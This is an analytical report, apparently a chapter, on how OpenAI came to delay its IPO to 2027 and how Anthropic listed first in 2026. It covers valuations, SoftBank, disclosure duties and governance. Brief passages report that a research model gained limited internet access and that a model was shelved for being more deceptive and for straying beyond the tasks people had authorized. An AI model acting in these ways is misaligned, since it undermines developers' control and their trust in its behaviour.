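OpenAI had reason to worry about the later buyers, because it also planned to sell some shares to small investors. People who had lost money on SpaceX might be less willing to buy shares in another expensive, unprofitable company a few months later. But SpaceX had traded for only two weeks, and its price also reflected its rockets, its satellites and Musk's reputation.

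### The $1 trillion condition

On June 25, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning toward a 2027 listing, citing three people involved in the discussions. OpenAI's advisers had given Altman a choice between going public in 2027 at a $1 trillion valuation and going public sooner at a lower one. He had called any cut to the $1 trillion target a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder.

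The advisers noted that SpaceX's share price had fallen from $202 to $153 and that technology investors were nervous and questioning whether AI companies could meet their promises. They warned that small investors were unlikely to be enthusiastic. The Decoder added that ChatGPT was stuck at about 900 million users, although it approached its target of a billion the following month.

Underwriters are paid only when a company sells its shares, so bankers who advised waiting were delaying their own fees, which makes their advice more credible. They risked little, though, because they could still expect to earn the fees in 2027, perhaps on a larger offering.

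#### How much higher $1 trillion was

The $1 trillion Altman wanted was 17 percent more than OpenAI's post-money valuation of $852 billion. Some reports compared it with the pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which made the increase look like 37 percent.

To raise $60 billion, OpenAI would have to sell 6 percent of itself at a $1 trillion valuation, or 7 percent at $852 billion. Keeping that extra percentage point for existing owners is a weak reason to put off an IPO for months.

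None of the reports gives Altman's reasoning, but he may have cared more about how a lower valuation would look. OpenAI would have been worth less than Anthropic's $965 billion, and an IPO at or below $852 billion would have left the March investors with no gain or a loss. At $1 trillion, the shares could fall almost 15 percent before those investors lost money.

#### What the refusal says about demand

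Rolfes argued that the delay showed OpenAI's management expected investors to value the company at less than $1 trillion. He said the paperwork and the banks were in place and "the only open variable was price", so a company that expected a $1 trillion valuation would have gone ahead.

The first part of this argument is persuasive, but Rolfes went too far in ruling out other obstacles. By June 25 the SEC had probably sent its first comments only days earlier, if at all. Friar had reportedly warned in the spring that OpenAI's financial controls were not ready, and nobody had reported that the company had since fixed them.

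The advisers' view of demand was also a forecast. OpenAI had not yet held any pre-IPO meetings with investors, according to a CNBC report cited by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*. Companies normally use these meetings to learn what large investors would pay. Without them, the advisers had to rely on SpaceX's share price and general market sentiment.

Rolfes estimated how much annualized revenue OpenAI would need to justify $1 trillion, starting from about $25 billion in July.

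| Valuation as a multiple of annualized revenue | Revenue needed for $1 trillion |
|---|---|
| 34.1, OpenAI's multiple in July | $29 billion |
| 20.5, Anthropic's multiple in July | $49 billion |
| 15, typical of a mature technology platform | $67 billion |

The second row probably makes the target look harder than it was, because Anthropic counts its sales through partners in full. If OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 30 percent, a reduction that Rolfes also considered, Anthropic's multiple was about 29. OpenAI would then need about $34 billion in revenue, still more than a third above what it had at the time, but it could reach that by 2027 if it kept growing quickly.

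#### What OpenAI could gain by waiting

A fall prospectus would have shown OpenAI's operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025. At about the same time, Anthropic expected to report its first operating profit, roughly $559 million in the June quarter. Rolfes noted that this figure left out share awards to staff, but it would still have made OpenAI look worse by comparison. If OpenAI listed in 2027, it could present its 2026 results instead, although auditors would first have to audit them.

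Businesses already provided more than 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue, and the company said their share was on track to reach half by the end of the year. A delay would also give it time to turn advertising from a trial into a regular source of income. Rolfes accepted that waiting could be rational for these reasons, but pointed out that OpenAI was betting on both its own results and a better market.

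OpenAI projected that it would burn about $27 billion in cash in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. If all the March investors paid, it would start 2027 with about $120 billion and end the year with about $57 billion. It could therefore afford to miss the 2026 date, but a second delay of a year would leave it much more dependent on private investors or lenders.

### Why SoftBank's shares fell

SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13 percent in Tokyo on June 26, their biggest drop during a trading day in more than three months, according to Wagatsuma (2026), in *SoftBank’s shares tumble after report of OpenAI’s IPO delay*. Hopes of a large gain from OpenAI's IPO had helped push the shares to record highs, and in May SoftBank had become more valuable than Toyota.

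Other technology shares fell that day too. Japan's Nikkei index lost about 4 percent and South Korea's Kospi about 6 percent, according to Morning Sun. The report about OpenAI therefore probably caused only part of SoftBank's decline, though SoftBank fell far more than the market.

SoftBank had agreed to invest almost $65 billion in OpenAI by October. At the March valuation, its stake was worth about $110 billion, Oninvest reported, citing MarketWatch. There was no market price to check that figure against.

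Investors often value a company like SoftBank at less than the total value of its holdings, a gap analysts call a conglomerate discount. For example, a company's shares might be worth $70 billion in total if it owns assets with a stated value of $100 billion but investors doubt that figure. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, told Bloomberg that listing OpenAI would make SoftBank easier to value and could reduce its discount.

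Lenders negotiating with SoftBank in June also found it hard to agree on what OpenAI's shares were worth, because the company was private. SoftBank was trying to borrow against its OpenAI shares and had already cut the amount it wanted from $10 billion to $6 billion. The talks stalled after it had secured about $5 billion in support, according to Traders Union's *SoftBank shares fall 8% as OpenAI-backed loan talks stall*.

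SoftBank also had a $40 billion bridge loan due in March 2027, which it had arranged to pay for its OpenAI investments, Quartz (2026) reported. A 2026 IPO would probably not have let it sell shares in time to repay the loan. Even if OpenAI had started trading on October 1, a standard 180-day lock-up would have lasted until the end of March. The main benefit to SoftBank would have been a public share price, which would have made it easier to replace the loan with longer-term borrowing.

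SoftBank kept investing on schedule after the report. On July 1, according to its own disclosure, it paid OpenAI the second $10 billion of the $30 billion it had pledged in February.

### The plan in July

Bloomberg reported on June 26 that OpenAI was considering a listing in 2027, after Anthropic's. This supported the *Times* story, although the two outlets may have had some of the same sources. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also slipped, according to Dina.

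The decision also mattered to smaller companies. Brian White, a technology banker at Piper Sandler, said OpenAI and Anthropic needed to go public before other software companies could follow, according to Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*. Those companies could use the two listings to judge how much investors would pay. But such large offerings could also leave less money for everyone else. SpaceX alone had raised far more than all US IPOs in 2025, which Rolfes puts at roughly $45 billion.

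OpenAI had still not announced a date or ruled one out. Rolfes expected it to wait until 2027, because he thought the market was more likely to recover than Altman was to change his mind about the price. He said he would reconsider if OpenAI published its S-1. OpenAI had to publish it by about November 26 to list before Christmas.

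## How the 2026 date was dropped, August and September 2026

OpenAI gave up on a 2026 listing in two steps. On August 19, Friar told staff that the company would be public in 2027, or sooner if business went well. On September 11, Altman ruled out 2026 in an interview with Fortune and gave AI safety as the reason. OpenAI had recently paused some of its training, and within weeks it paused training again and shelved a model. But its advisers had doubted a 2026 listing in June, before any of these pauses.

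### Friar's message to staff

Friar told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027" and could still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", according to PYMNTS. Two people familiar with her remarks described them to CNBC. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that she called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion round in March gave OpenAI flexibility on timing.

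Friar also told staff that Anthropic might go public as early as September and that this was fine, because "we are running our own race". In January, OpenAI's executives had reportedly feared that Anthropic would go public first. Her reassurance is weak evidence that they had stopped worrying, since a finance chief would be unlikely to tell employees about such a fear.

The staff had reason to be nervous, because the press had reported the day before that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue for the first time. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn gives the figures.

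| Second quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | More than $11.5 billion (preliminary) |
| Growth from the first quarter | 18% | More than 140% |
| Operating result | A larger loss than in the first quarter | A small profit |

Anthropic counts partner sales in full, but that does not explain the gap. Even if using OpenAI's method cut Anthropic's revenue by 30 percent, the gap would still be about $8 billion.

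OpenAI was doing reasonably well against its own plan, and its first quarter looked poor mainly because Anthropic's was so good. OpenAI had taken in $5.7 billion in the quarter, and growth of 18 percent every quarter would bring the year's total to $29.7 billion, just short of its $30 billion target.

Friar showed the staff more recent figures, in which OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen 35 percent since the start of July and its annualized business revenue had risen 50 percent. At a Goldman Sachs conference on September 8, she said that annualized revenue had grown 20 percent from June to July, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*. OpenAI had told investors that new models released in July had caused the recovery.

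Some investors were also uneasy about the number of executives leaving. Besides Simo and Dresser, OpenAI had lost Brad Lightcap, who had been there for eight years, and its head of data centers, Chris Malone. Brockman told CNBC that such departures were not that unusual.

### The first pause and the "missteps"

On August 18, the day before Friar's meeting, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its safeguards after the Hugging Face attack in July.

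The pause does not appear in accounts of Friar's remarks the next day. She said an earlier listing would depend on growth, which suggests OpenAI did not yet see safety as a reason to rule out 2026.

Later in August, Altman admitted to TIME that OpenAI had made "some missteps" in product direction and in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in both, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). It had closed its video app, Sora, and shelved its web browser, Atlas. The admission is therefore better evidence of business problems than of safety problems.

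In the same interview, Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might be capable of more advanced cyberattacks. It froze some experiments and tightened its safeguards, then released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

### What Altman told Fortune

On September 8, the week of the interview, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Altman told employees that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026).

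Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, interviewed Altman on September 11 and published the conversation the next day. He told her that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. When she pressed him on the year, he answered, "I would say not 2026."

His argument started from what the models could now do. Shontell (2026) reports in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* that he called the Hugging Face attack the "biggest single redirection" in OpenAI's safeguards and policy. He thought OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could monitor and control it, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Without one, OpenAI would have to slow down, pause or withhold the model.

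Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", which was why it had put up with its complicated nonprofit structure for so long. He said OpenAI also had to work out common safety standards with governments and other AI companies, and that he was happy to do that "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

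He thought the timing depended on society as well as the company, because people needed time to adjust to models "at each level of capability". He also said OpenAI felt no pressure to list, which was believable because it had raised so much money in March.

Altman's argument about shareholders is less convincing than it sounds. The Foundation's control and its safety powers would survive an ordinary IPO, so the structure he praised would still protect unpopular decisions. He also said he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to stop development (Shontell, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*). If so, new shareholders should not change what he decides. His practical argument is better. A listed company that keeps changing its plans has to explain each change to thousands of investors, and its share price may fall every time.

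Shin (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* that Altman had already made a version of this argument in 2023. But he did not say in September 2026 what would have to improve before OpenAI could list. His quoted words also do not promise a listing in 2027. Shontell's summary gives that year, while Estrada wrote "2027 or later".

When OpenAI decided against listing in 2026, it still had about 11 weeks to publish its S-1 in time to list before Christmas. Estrada called Altman's answer the first on-the-record confirmation that the IPO would not happen in 2026, since unnamed people had relayed Friar's remarks.

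### The second pause and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped training again nine days after the interview. It explained in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

On September 28, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

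These events show that Altman was describing a real possibility, because OpenAI gave up a planned product within three weeks of saying it might have to. They could not have caused the September 11 decision.

They would also have come at a bad time for an IPO. If OpenAI had aimed to start trading on October 1, the whole road show would have fallen within the second pause, and investors would have learned about the shelved model two days before pricing. OpenAI would have had to update its prospectus and probably postpone the sale.

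### The same decisions in a listed company

#### Disclosure

No rule requires a listed company to report every pause in training. Form 8-K does not specifically list a pause or a late product among the events a company must report. But the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require listed companies to promptly release news likely to affect their share price significantly.

OpenAI would therefore have to judge whether each pause mattered to investors. A short one that delayed no product might not matter much, but shelving the next flagship model probably would, and OpenAI could not wait for the press to report it. Until the news was public, employees who knew about it could not legally trade their shares. That would be a nuisance at a company that pays its staff heavily in stock, particularly if pauses became common.

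The reasons could be harder to publish than the decision. Investors would want to know how long a problem might last, but a detailed account of how a model escaped could help attackers. Lawyers would also want to check every word, at a time when OpenAI might need to warn other companies quickly.

#### Quarterly results

Suppose OpenAI were public and had forecast $12 billion of revenue for the fourth quarter, including $500 million a month from a model due in mid-October. If it shelved that model and released a replacement in mid-November, it would lose about $500 million, or 4 percent of the quarter's forecast revenue. Most investors could accept that loss, but they might worry more about whether the replacement would fail the same tests.

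The September pause ran into October, so OpenAI would have discussed it in its report for the third quarter, due in mid-November. Management must describe known problems that are likely to affect future results, and stricter safety reviews that slow releases could well be one of them. Executives would feel some pressure to finish a review before the quarter ended, even if nobody ordered them to hurry.

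#### Shareholder suits

OpenAI's charter largely protects the decision to pause, so lawsuits over the company's statements are a bigger risk. If an executive told investors that a model was on schedule when he knew it was failing its safety tests, and the shares fell when the truth came out, investors could sue for their losses. They would have to prove that he misled them knowingly or recklessly.

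The law is stricter about the S-1, where a company can be liable for a serious misstatement even if it made an honest mistake. OpenAI's safety procedures were changing from month to month in the summer of 2026, so a description written in August could have been wrong by October. On September 14, Fortune reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI's latest releases might have violated California's AI safety law, and OpenAI would have had to consider whether to include that too.

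These duties support Altman's claim that waiting was sensible, but they do not make a listing impossible. Drug companies regularly announce failed trials and stay listed, but their investors know from the start that most drugs fail. OpenAI would need to persuade its shareholders to expect canceled models in the same way.

### Was it safety or money?

Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that OpenAI's likely listing date had been 2027 for months, while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety. Stan wrongly places Friar's August message to staff before the June reports, but the main point holds. Stan also accepts that the safety explanation could still be true.

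The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Doubts about 2026 begin after a safety failure | The *Times* reported them on June 25, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
| Safety | OpenAI gives up sales to reduce risk | It paused training twice and shelved a model |
| Safety | The date slips even though sales are growing | Altman ruled out 2026 about three weeks after Friar reported fast growth |
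| Safety | Other companies with the same fears also wait | Anthropic called for slower development in September and listed in November |
| Money | Doubts begin when the price looks too low | Advisers raised them after SpaceX's shares fell |
| Money | Better sales make a 2026 listing more likely | Friar said they could, but Altman then ruled it out |
| Money | OpenAI looks for private funding instead | It began new talks in September |

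The strongest evidence against the safety explanation comes from June, when Altman's advisers based their doubts on the stock market and he insisted on a $1 trillion valuation. He had given self-improving AI as a reason to wait in a message to staff earlier that month, but nobody reported that the advisers had mentioned this reason.

The money explanation does not fit well with what happened after Friar's speech. According to ThePrint, OpenAI had about $40 billion in annualized revenue in August. A $1 trillion valuation was 25 times that, and private investors had paid about 35 times revenue in the spring. If they would still pay that much, OpenAI could easily have met Altman's condition.

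Public investors might not have valued OpenAI as highly. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by late August, and its last private valuation, set in May, was $965 billion, or about 15 times that revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $600 billion. If Anthropic's revenue was 30 percent lower when counted by OpenAI's method, OpenAI's value would have been about $850 billion, still short of $1 trillion. The May valuation was out of date by August, so this comparison shows only that the price could still have been an obstacle.

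Safety and money are also hard to separate because safety problems can lower a company's share price. Fortune reported that chipmakers' shares fell on September 14, the first trading day after Altman's interview and Amodei's call for slower development. If AI companies slow down, they may buy fewer chips and release fewer products, and investors who expect less revenue will pay less for the companies' shares. Altman could sincerely have thought the timing was bad for safety reasons while his bankers thought it was a bad time to sell shares.

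He also had reason to prefer the safety explanation in public. Saying that investors might not pay $1 trillion would have weakened OpenAI's position in the private funding talks that began that month and worried employees whose pay depended on the share price. This is a reason to be careful with his account, though it may still be true.

General market conditions may be another reason. Ma noted that the war with Iran had escalated again and pushed up oil prices. But Anthropic sold its shares two months later, so the market was not closed to AI companies for long.

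Most likely, the expected date moved to 2027 in June because of doubts about the price, and perhaps about OpenAI's accounts and controls, and safety concerns then helped persuade Altman to rule out the small remaining chance of a 2026 listing. If OpenAI had been confident in June of a $1 trillion valuation, it might well have been in the middle of an IPO when its safety problems became public.

Outsiders cannot fully test this account because nobody has published what the advisers told Altman in September, what large investors would have paid, or whether the board and the Foundation's safety committee discussed the date. It is also unclear how far the SEC's review had got and whether Friar was satisfied with the financial controls.

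Some of this should become public if OpenAI lists, because the SEC normally releases its comment letters and the company's replies after the offering. If the letters show that OpenAI was still answering basic accounting questions in September, it could hardly have listed in 2026, whatever Altman thought about safety. If the SEC had finished its review by then, the company did have a choice about whether to list that year.

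## Anthropic lists first, October to December 2026

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after the largest IPO on record. It had announced its draft S-1 in June, a week before OpenAI, and priced its shares about 24 weeks later. At that pace OpenAI would have priced around November 25, so submitting a draft in June still left time to list in the fourth quarter. Anthropic's listing probably made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, but OpenAI's own revenue and losses mattered more.

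### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26. Nolan reported that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI took in about $12.4 billion in the same six months, according to press reports.

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic counts those sales in full. If the cloud companies kept 20 percent of those sales, Anthropic's half-year revenue would have been about $14.7 billion by OpenAI's method. With the 30 percent reduction in total revenue that Rolfes considered in July, it would have been $11.4 billion, slightly less than OpenAI's.

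Anthropic's net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and it had to record a loss as their value rose. OpenAI's 2025 accounts included a similar charge. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.1 billion a year earlier, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Leaving out share awards and noncash charitable donations, it reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion.

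Anthropic also estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. It could lose some of that revenue if it enforced the rules more strictly.

An amendment in early November added third-quarter results. Revenue reached $17.0 billion, more than in the whole first half, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It had spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly revenue growth had also slowed, from more than 140 percent to at most about 48 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expected growth to pick up again by the end of the year.

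Estimates of Anthropic's computing obligations differed widely. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlighted $441 billion, Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion, and the early November amendment listed $895.4 billion. The smaller figures probably leave out some of the contracts. Anthropic has to spend $70 billion of the total within 12 months, according to *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026).

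That $70 billion is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The full $895.4 billion is about 13 times that revenue. OpenAI's cloud contracts, worth about $710 billion when signed, are about 14 times its annualized revenue of $50 billion. So Anthropic has bet almost as much on future growth as OpenAI, relative to sales, but Anthropic's existing business was already close to breaking even.

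### An offering of $81 billion, or $119.5 billion

Before the filing, press reports suggested a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Expectations then fell to about $1 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. Banks had received terms for a slightly larger and more expensive offering the night before, but Anthropic replaced those terms within hours.

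Anthropic initially offered 825 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). By November 12, investors had reportedly ordered several times that number (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Anthropic increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them at $83 each, above its price range. Investors were nervous at the time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just lost his job, and several technology companies had recently withdrawn their IPOs.

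At its offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion some had expected. This "fully diluted" valuation includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Amazon, for example, holds notes that convert into 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

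Counting only existing shares, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, much less than the $1.5 trillion that includes promised shares. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) cites Dow Jones Market Data, which put the company's market value at $999.5 billion when the share price touched $75.61 on November 24. That implies about 13.2 billion existing shares. Private valuations such as OpenAI's $852 billion usually include promised shares, so $1.5 trillion is the better figure to compare with them.

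The banks also had an option to buy another 147 million shares, 15 percent of the offering, at $83 each. Banks typically sell 15 percent more shares than an offering contains, so they owe investors shares they do not yet have. If the price rises in the first days of trading, they use the option to get those shares from the company. If it falls, they can buy them on the market instead, which supports the price.

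When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used the whole option, which added $12.2 billion. Seven suppliers also bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price.

| | Shares (millions) | Value at $83 (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the original offering | 956.4 | $79.4 |
| Shares sold by existing holders | 23.6 | $2.0 |
| **Original offering** | **980.0** | **$81.3** |
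| Banks' option | 147.0 | $12.2 |
| **Full public offering** | **1,127.0** | **$93.5** |
| Private sale to suppliers | 313.3 | $26.0 |
| **Total** | **1,440.3** | **$119.5** |

Reports that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion include the private sale. The total was $107.3 billion before the banks used their option and $119.5 billion afterward. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and the $2 billion that went to existing holders, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

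The record also holds when both companies' options are counted, which brings SpaceX's total to $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

The suppliers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. As with OpenAI's suppliers, their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than the public offering. Google bought about $10 billion of shares, but this halved the $20 billion of further financing that Anthropic could request from it, so the money was not entirely new.

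### The first two weeks of trading

| Anthropic's shares | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, November 18 | $83.00 | |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | +34% |
| Highest price by November 24 | $115 | +39% |
| First close, November 19 | About $97 | +17% |
| Close on November 20 | $88.91 | +7% |
| Lowest price on November 24 | $75.61 | −9% |
| Close on November 24 | $81.91 | −1% |
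| December 4 | About $120 | +45% |

Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent on their first day of trading, the Associated Press reported. Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) reported that they first closed below the offer price on their fourth day. The reason they fell so far that day was not immediately clear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026) reported that one analyst called the fall "the real price discovery", while Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive.

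Two features of the offering may have made the swings larger. Only about 8.5 percent of the company's shares were sold to the public, so a modest change in demand could move the price a long way. The banks had also used their whole option by November 20, so they probably had few shares left to buy back when the price fell four days later.

By December 4 Anthropic's share price had risen 47 percent from its November 24 close. The shares it had sold to the public for $91.6 billion were then worth about $133 billion. With hindsight, Anthropic could have asked for more, although on November 24 the offering price had seemed slightly too high.

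### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both public benefit corporations that give outside shareholders little power. Anthropic's founders share control of the company with a trust, while a single nonprofit controls OpenAI.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board through a single Class T share. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Four of the five seats were filled in late October, including one by former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. The seven founders jointly own a company that holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that neither share entitles its holder to profits.

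| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Trust chooses most of them, and the founders' share decides the rest | The Foundation chooses all of them |
| Financial interest of the controlling body | None for the Trust, though the founders own ordinary shares | About 22% of the company by this year's estimate, plus a warrant |
| Power of the founders | 50.1% of most other votes | No special voting rights reported |
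| Power of outside shareholders | Up to 49.9% of most votes, too little to win without the founders | A two-thirds vote can remove up to a third of the board in a year |
| How control could end | The founders' share lapses if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days | The Foundation gives up its special shares or agrees to weaker rights |
| Safety decisions | Directors balance shareholders' interests, other people's interests and the mission | Directors may consider only the mission |
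| Outside supervision | No comparable agreement reported | Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Both companies use the name "Class N" for different kinds of shares. OpenAI's Class N shares give the Foundation control, while Anthropic's are held by its suppliers and normally have no votes.

The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they could do so and still hold 50.1 percent of the vote. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. At OpenAI, by contrast, the Foundation's board could dismiss Altman.

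The Trust is less powerful than its majority suggests. Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees together can overrule it. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October, before the IPO. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. OpenAI has a different weakness, the overlap between its two boards.

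In June, PitchBook considered Anthropic's structure simpler than OpenAI's but did not know whether the founders would have control or whether the Trust would survive. Anthropic answered both questions in its S-1, and investors still ordered more shares than it was selling. Weak voting rights alone are therefore unlikely to stop OpenAI from listing.

Unequal voting rights are also common. The IPO expert Jay Ritter found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Founders of promising companies may find it easier to keep control, so this does not show that weak voting rights raise returns.

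Investors can learn less from Anthropic's listing about OpenAI's stricter safety rule, because Anthropic does not have that rule. Nobody yet knows how much less public investors would pay for a company with such a rule.

### Did it matter who listed first?

In January, journalists and analysts had suggested that the first AI company to list could draw investors who were waiting to buy shares in one, avoid an unflattering comparison with a rival, influence how analysts valued the industry, and attract staff with shares they could sell.

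#### Money for AI shares

Anthropic benefited from listing first. The BBC described it as the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public, and the first trades, at $111.50, suggest that many investors had been waiting to invest in one. Anthropic planned to sell about 20 percent of the offering, worth roughly $16 billion at its final size, to small investors, many of whom OpenAI had also hoped to attract.

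But there is little sign that investors had only a fixed amount to spend. Anthropic raised even more than SpaceX had five months earlier, and investors did not appear to have sold off SpaceX to pay for it. SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion the day before Anthropic's debut, up from $1.77 trillion at its own IPO. A third large offering could still be more than investors are willing to buy, so the full test will come when OpenAI lists.

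#### The comparison

The comparison with Anthropic probably hurt OpenAI more. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, which the *Financial Times* noted was more than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss was about one twenty-fourth of that $13.5 billion.

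An unnamed investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that "the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". This is one person's opinion, but there is a plausible reason for it. Investors in OpenAI's latest private round were reportedly frustrated by how little they could learn about its finances. Once they could buy shares in a rival that published its accounts, and sell them on any trading day, they had less reason to accept OpenAI's secrecy.

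#### Measures and staff

Anthropic also got to choose first which measures to emphasize. It publishes its adjusted operating margin, which reached 19 percent in the second quarter, and analysts will probably ask OpenAI for the same measure. The advantage is small, since OpenAI's S-1 would have to show its operating losses anyway.

There is no good evidence yet that the listing helped Anthropic take researchers from OpenAI. Ortutay wrote that employees could begin to sell their vested shares, but two weeks of trading is too short to judge the listing's effect on hiring.

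#### Separating order from results

OpenAI's difficulties began before Anthropic published its S-1. In September, OpenAI sought private funding at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion and told investors that its annualized revenue would be about $50 billion, almost $20 billion less than it had indicated in August. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times revenue of $70 billion. At the same multiple, revenue of $50 billion supports a valuation of $1 trillion, so the lower revenue figure alone could explain a $400 billion difference in valuation.

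Listing first would not have avoided this problem. If OpenAI had started trading on October 1, it would have had to disclose the correction during its road show or explain it to new shareholders almost immediately, because the press reported the lower revenue figure a week later. Parts of Anthropic's draft S-1 had leaked by then, so investors could have compared the two companies without waiting for the public version.

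The wider market does not fully explain OpenAI's trouble either. Landymore describes a broad fall in AI shares over worries about spending and possible regulation, but Anthropic's shares rose sharply between November 24 and December 4. This suggests investors were still willing to buy shares in a company whose results they liked.

Because the two companies' growth and losses were so different, Anthropic's listing made OpenAI's weaknesses easier to see and gave investors a convenient alternative. If their results had been similar, listing first would probably have given Anthropic only a modest advantage.

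### What OpenAI gained by watching

OpenAI can now read its main competitor's accounts while keeping its own private. It knows Anthropic's quarterly margins, how much Anthropic depends on cloud marketplaces and how much computing power Anthropic has promised to buy. The SEC's comments on Anthropic's draft filings should also become public, and OpenAI's lawyers can use them to prepare for similar questions.

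OpenAI can also estimate its value from Anthropic's share price. The offer price valued Anthropic at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, and by December 4 the multiple was about 32. At those multiples, OpenAI's $50 billion in revenue would make it worth $1.1 trillion or $1.6 trillion. Both are above Altman's $1 trillion minimum, but investors would probably pay less for each dollar of OpenAI's revenue because OpenAI is growing more slowly and losing much more money. At 15 times revenue, it would be worth $750 billion.

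Forlini wrote that Anthropic's share price could bode well for OpenAI if OpenAI improved its own business and timed its listing carefully. The timing may be difficult. If Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed to a standard 180-day lock-up, it will expire around May 17, 2027, and many more AI shares could reach the market in the same half-year that OpenAI hopes to list.

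## OpenAI's revenue, spending and private fundraising, September to December 2026

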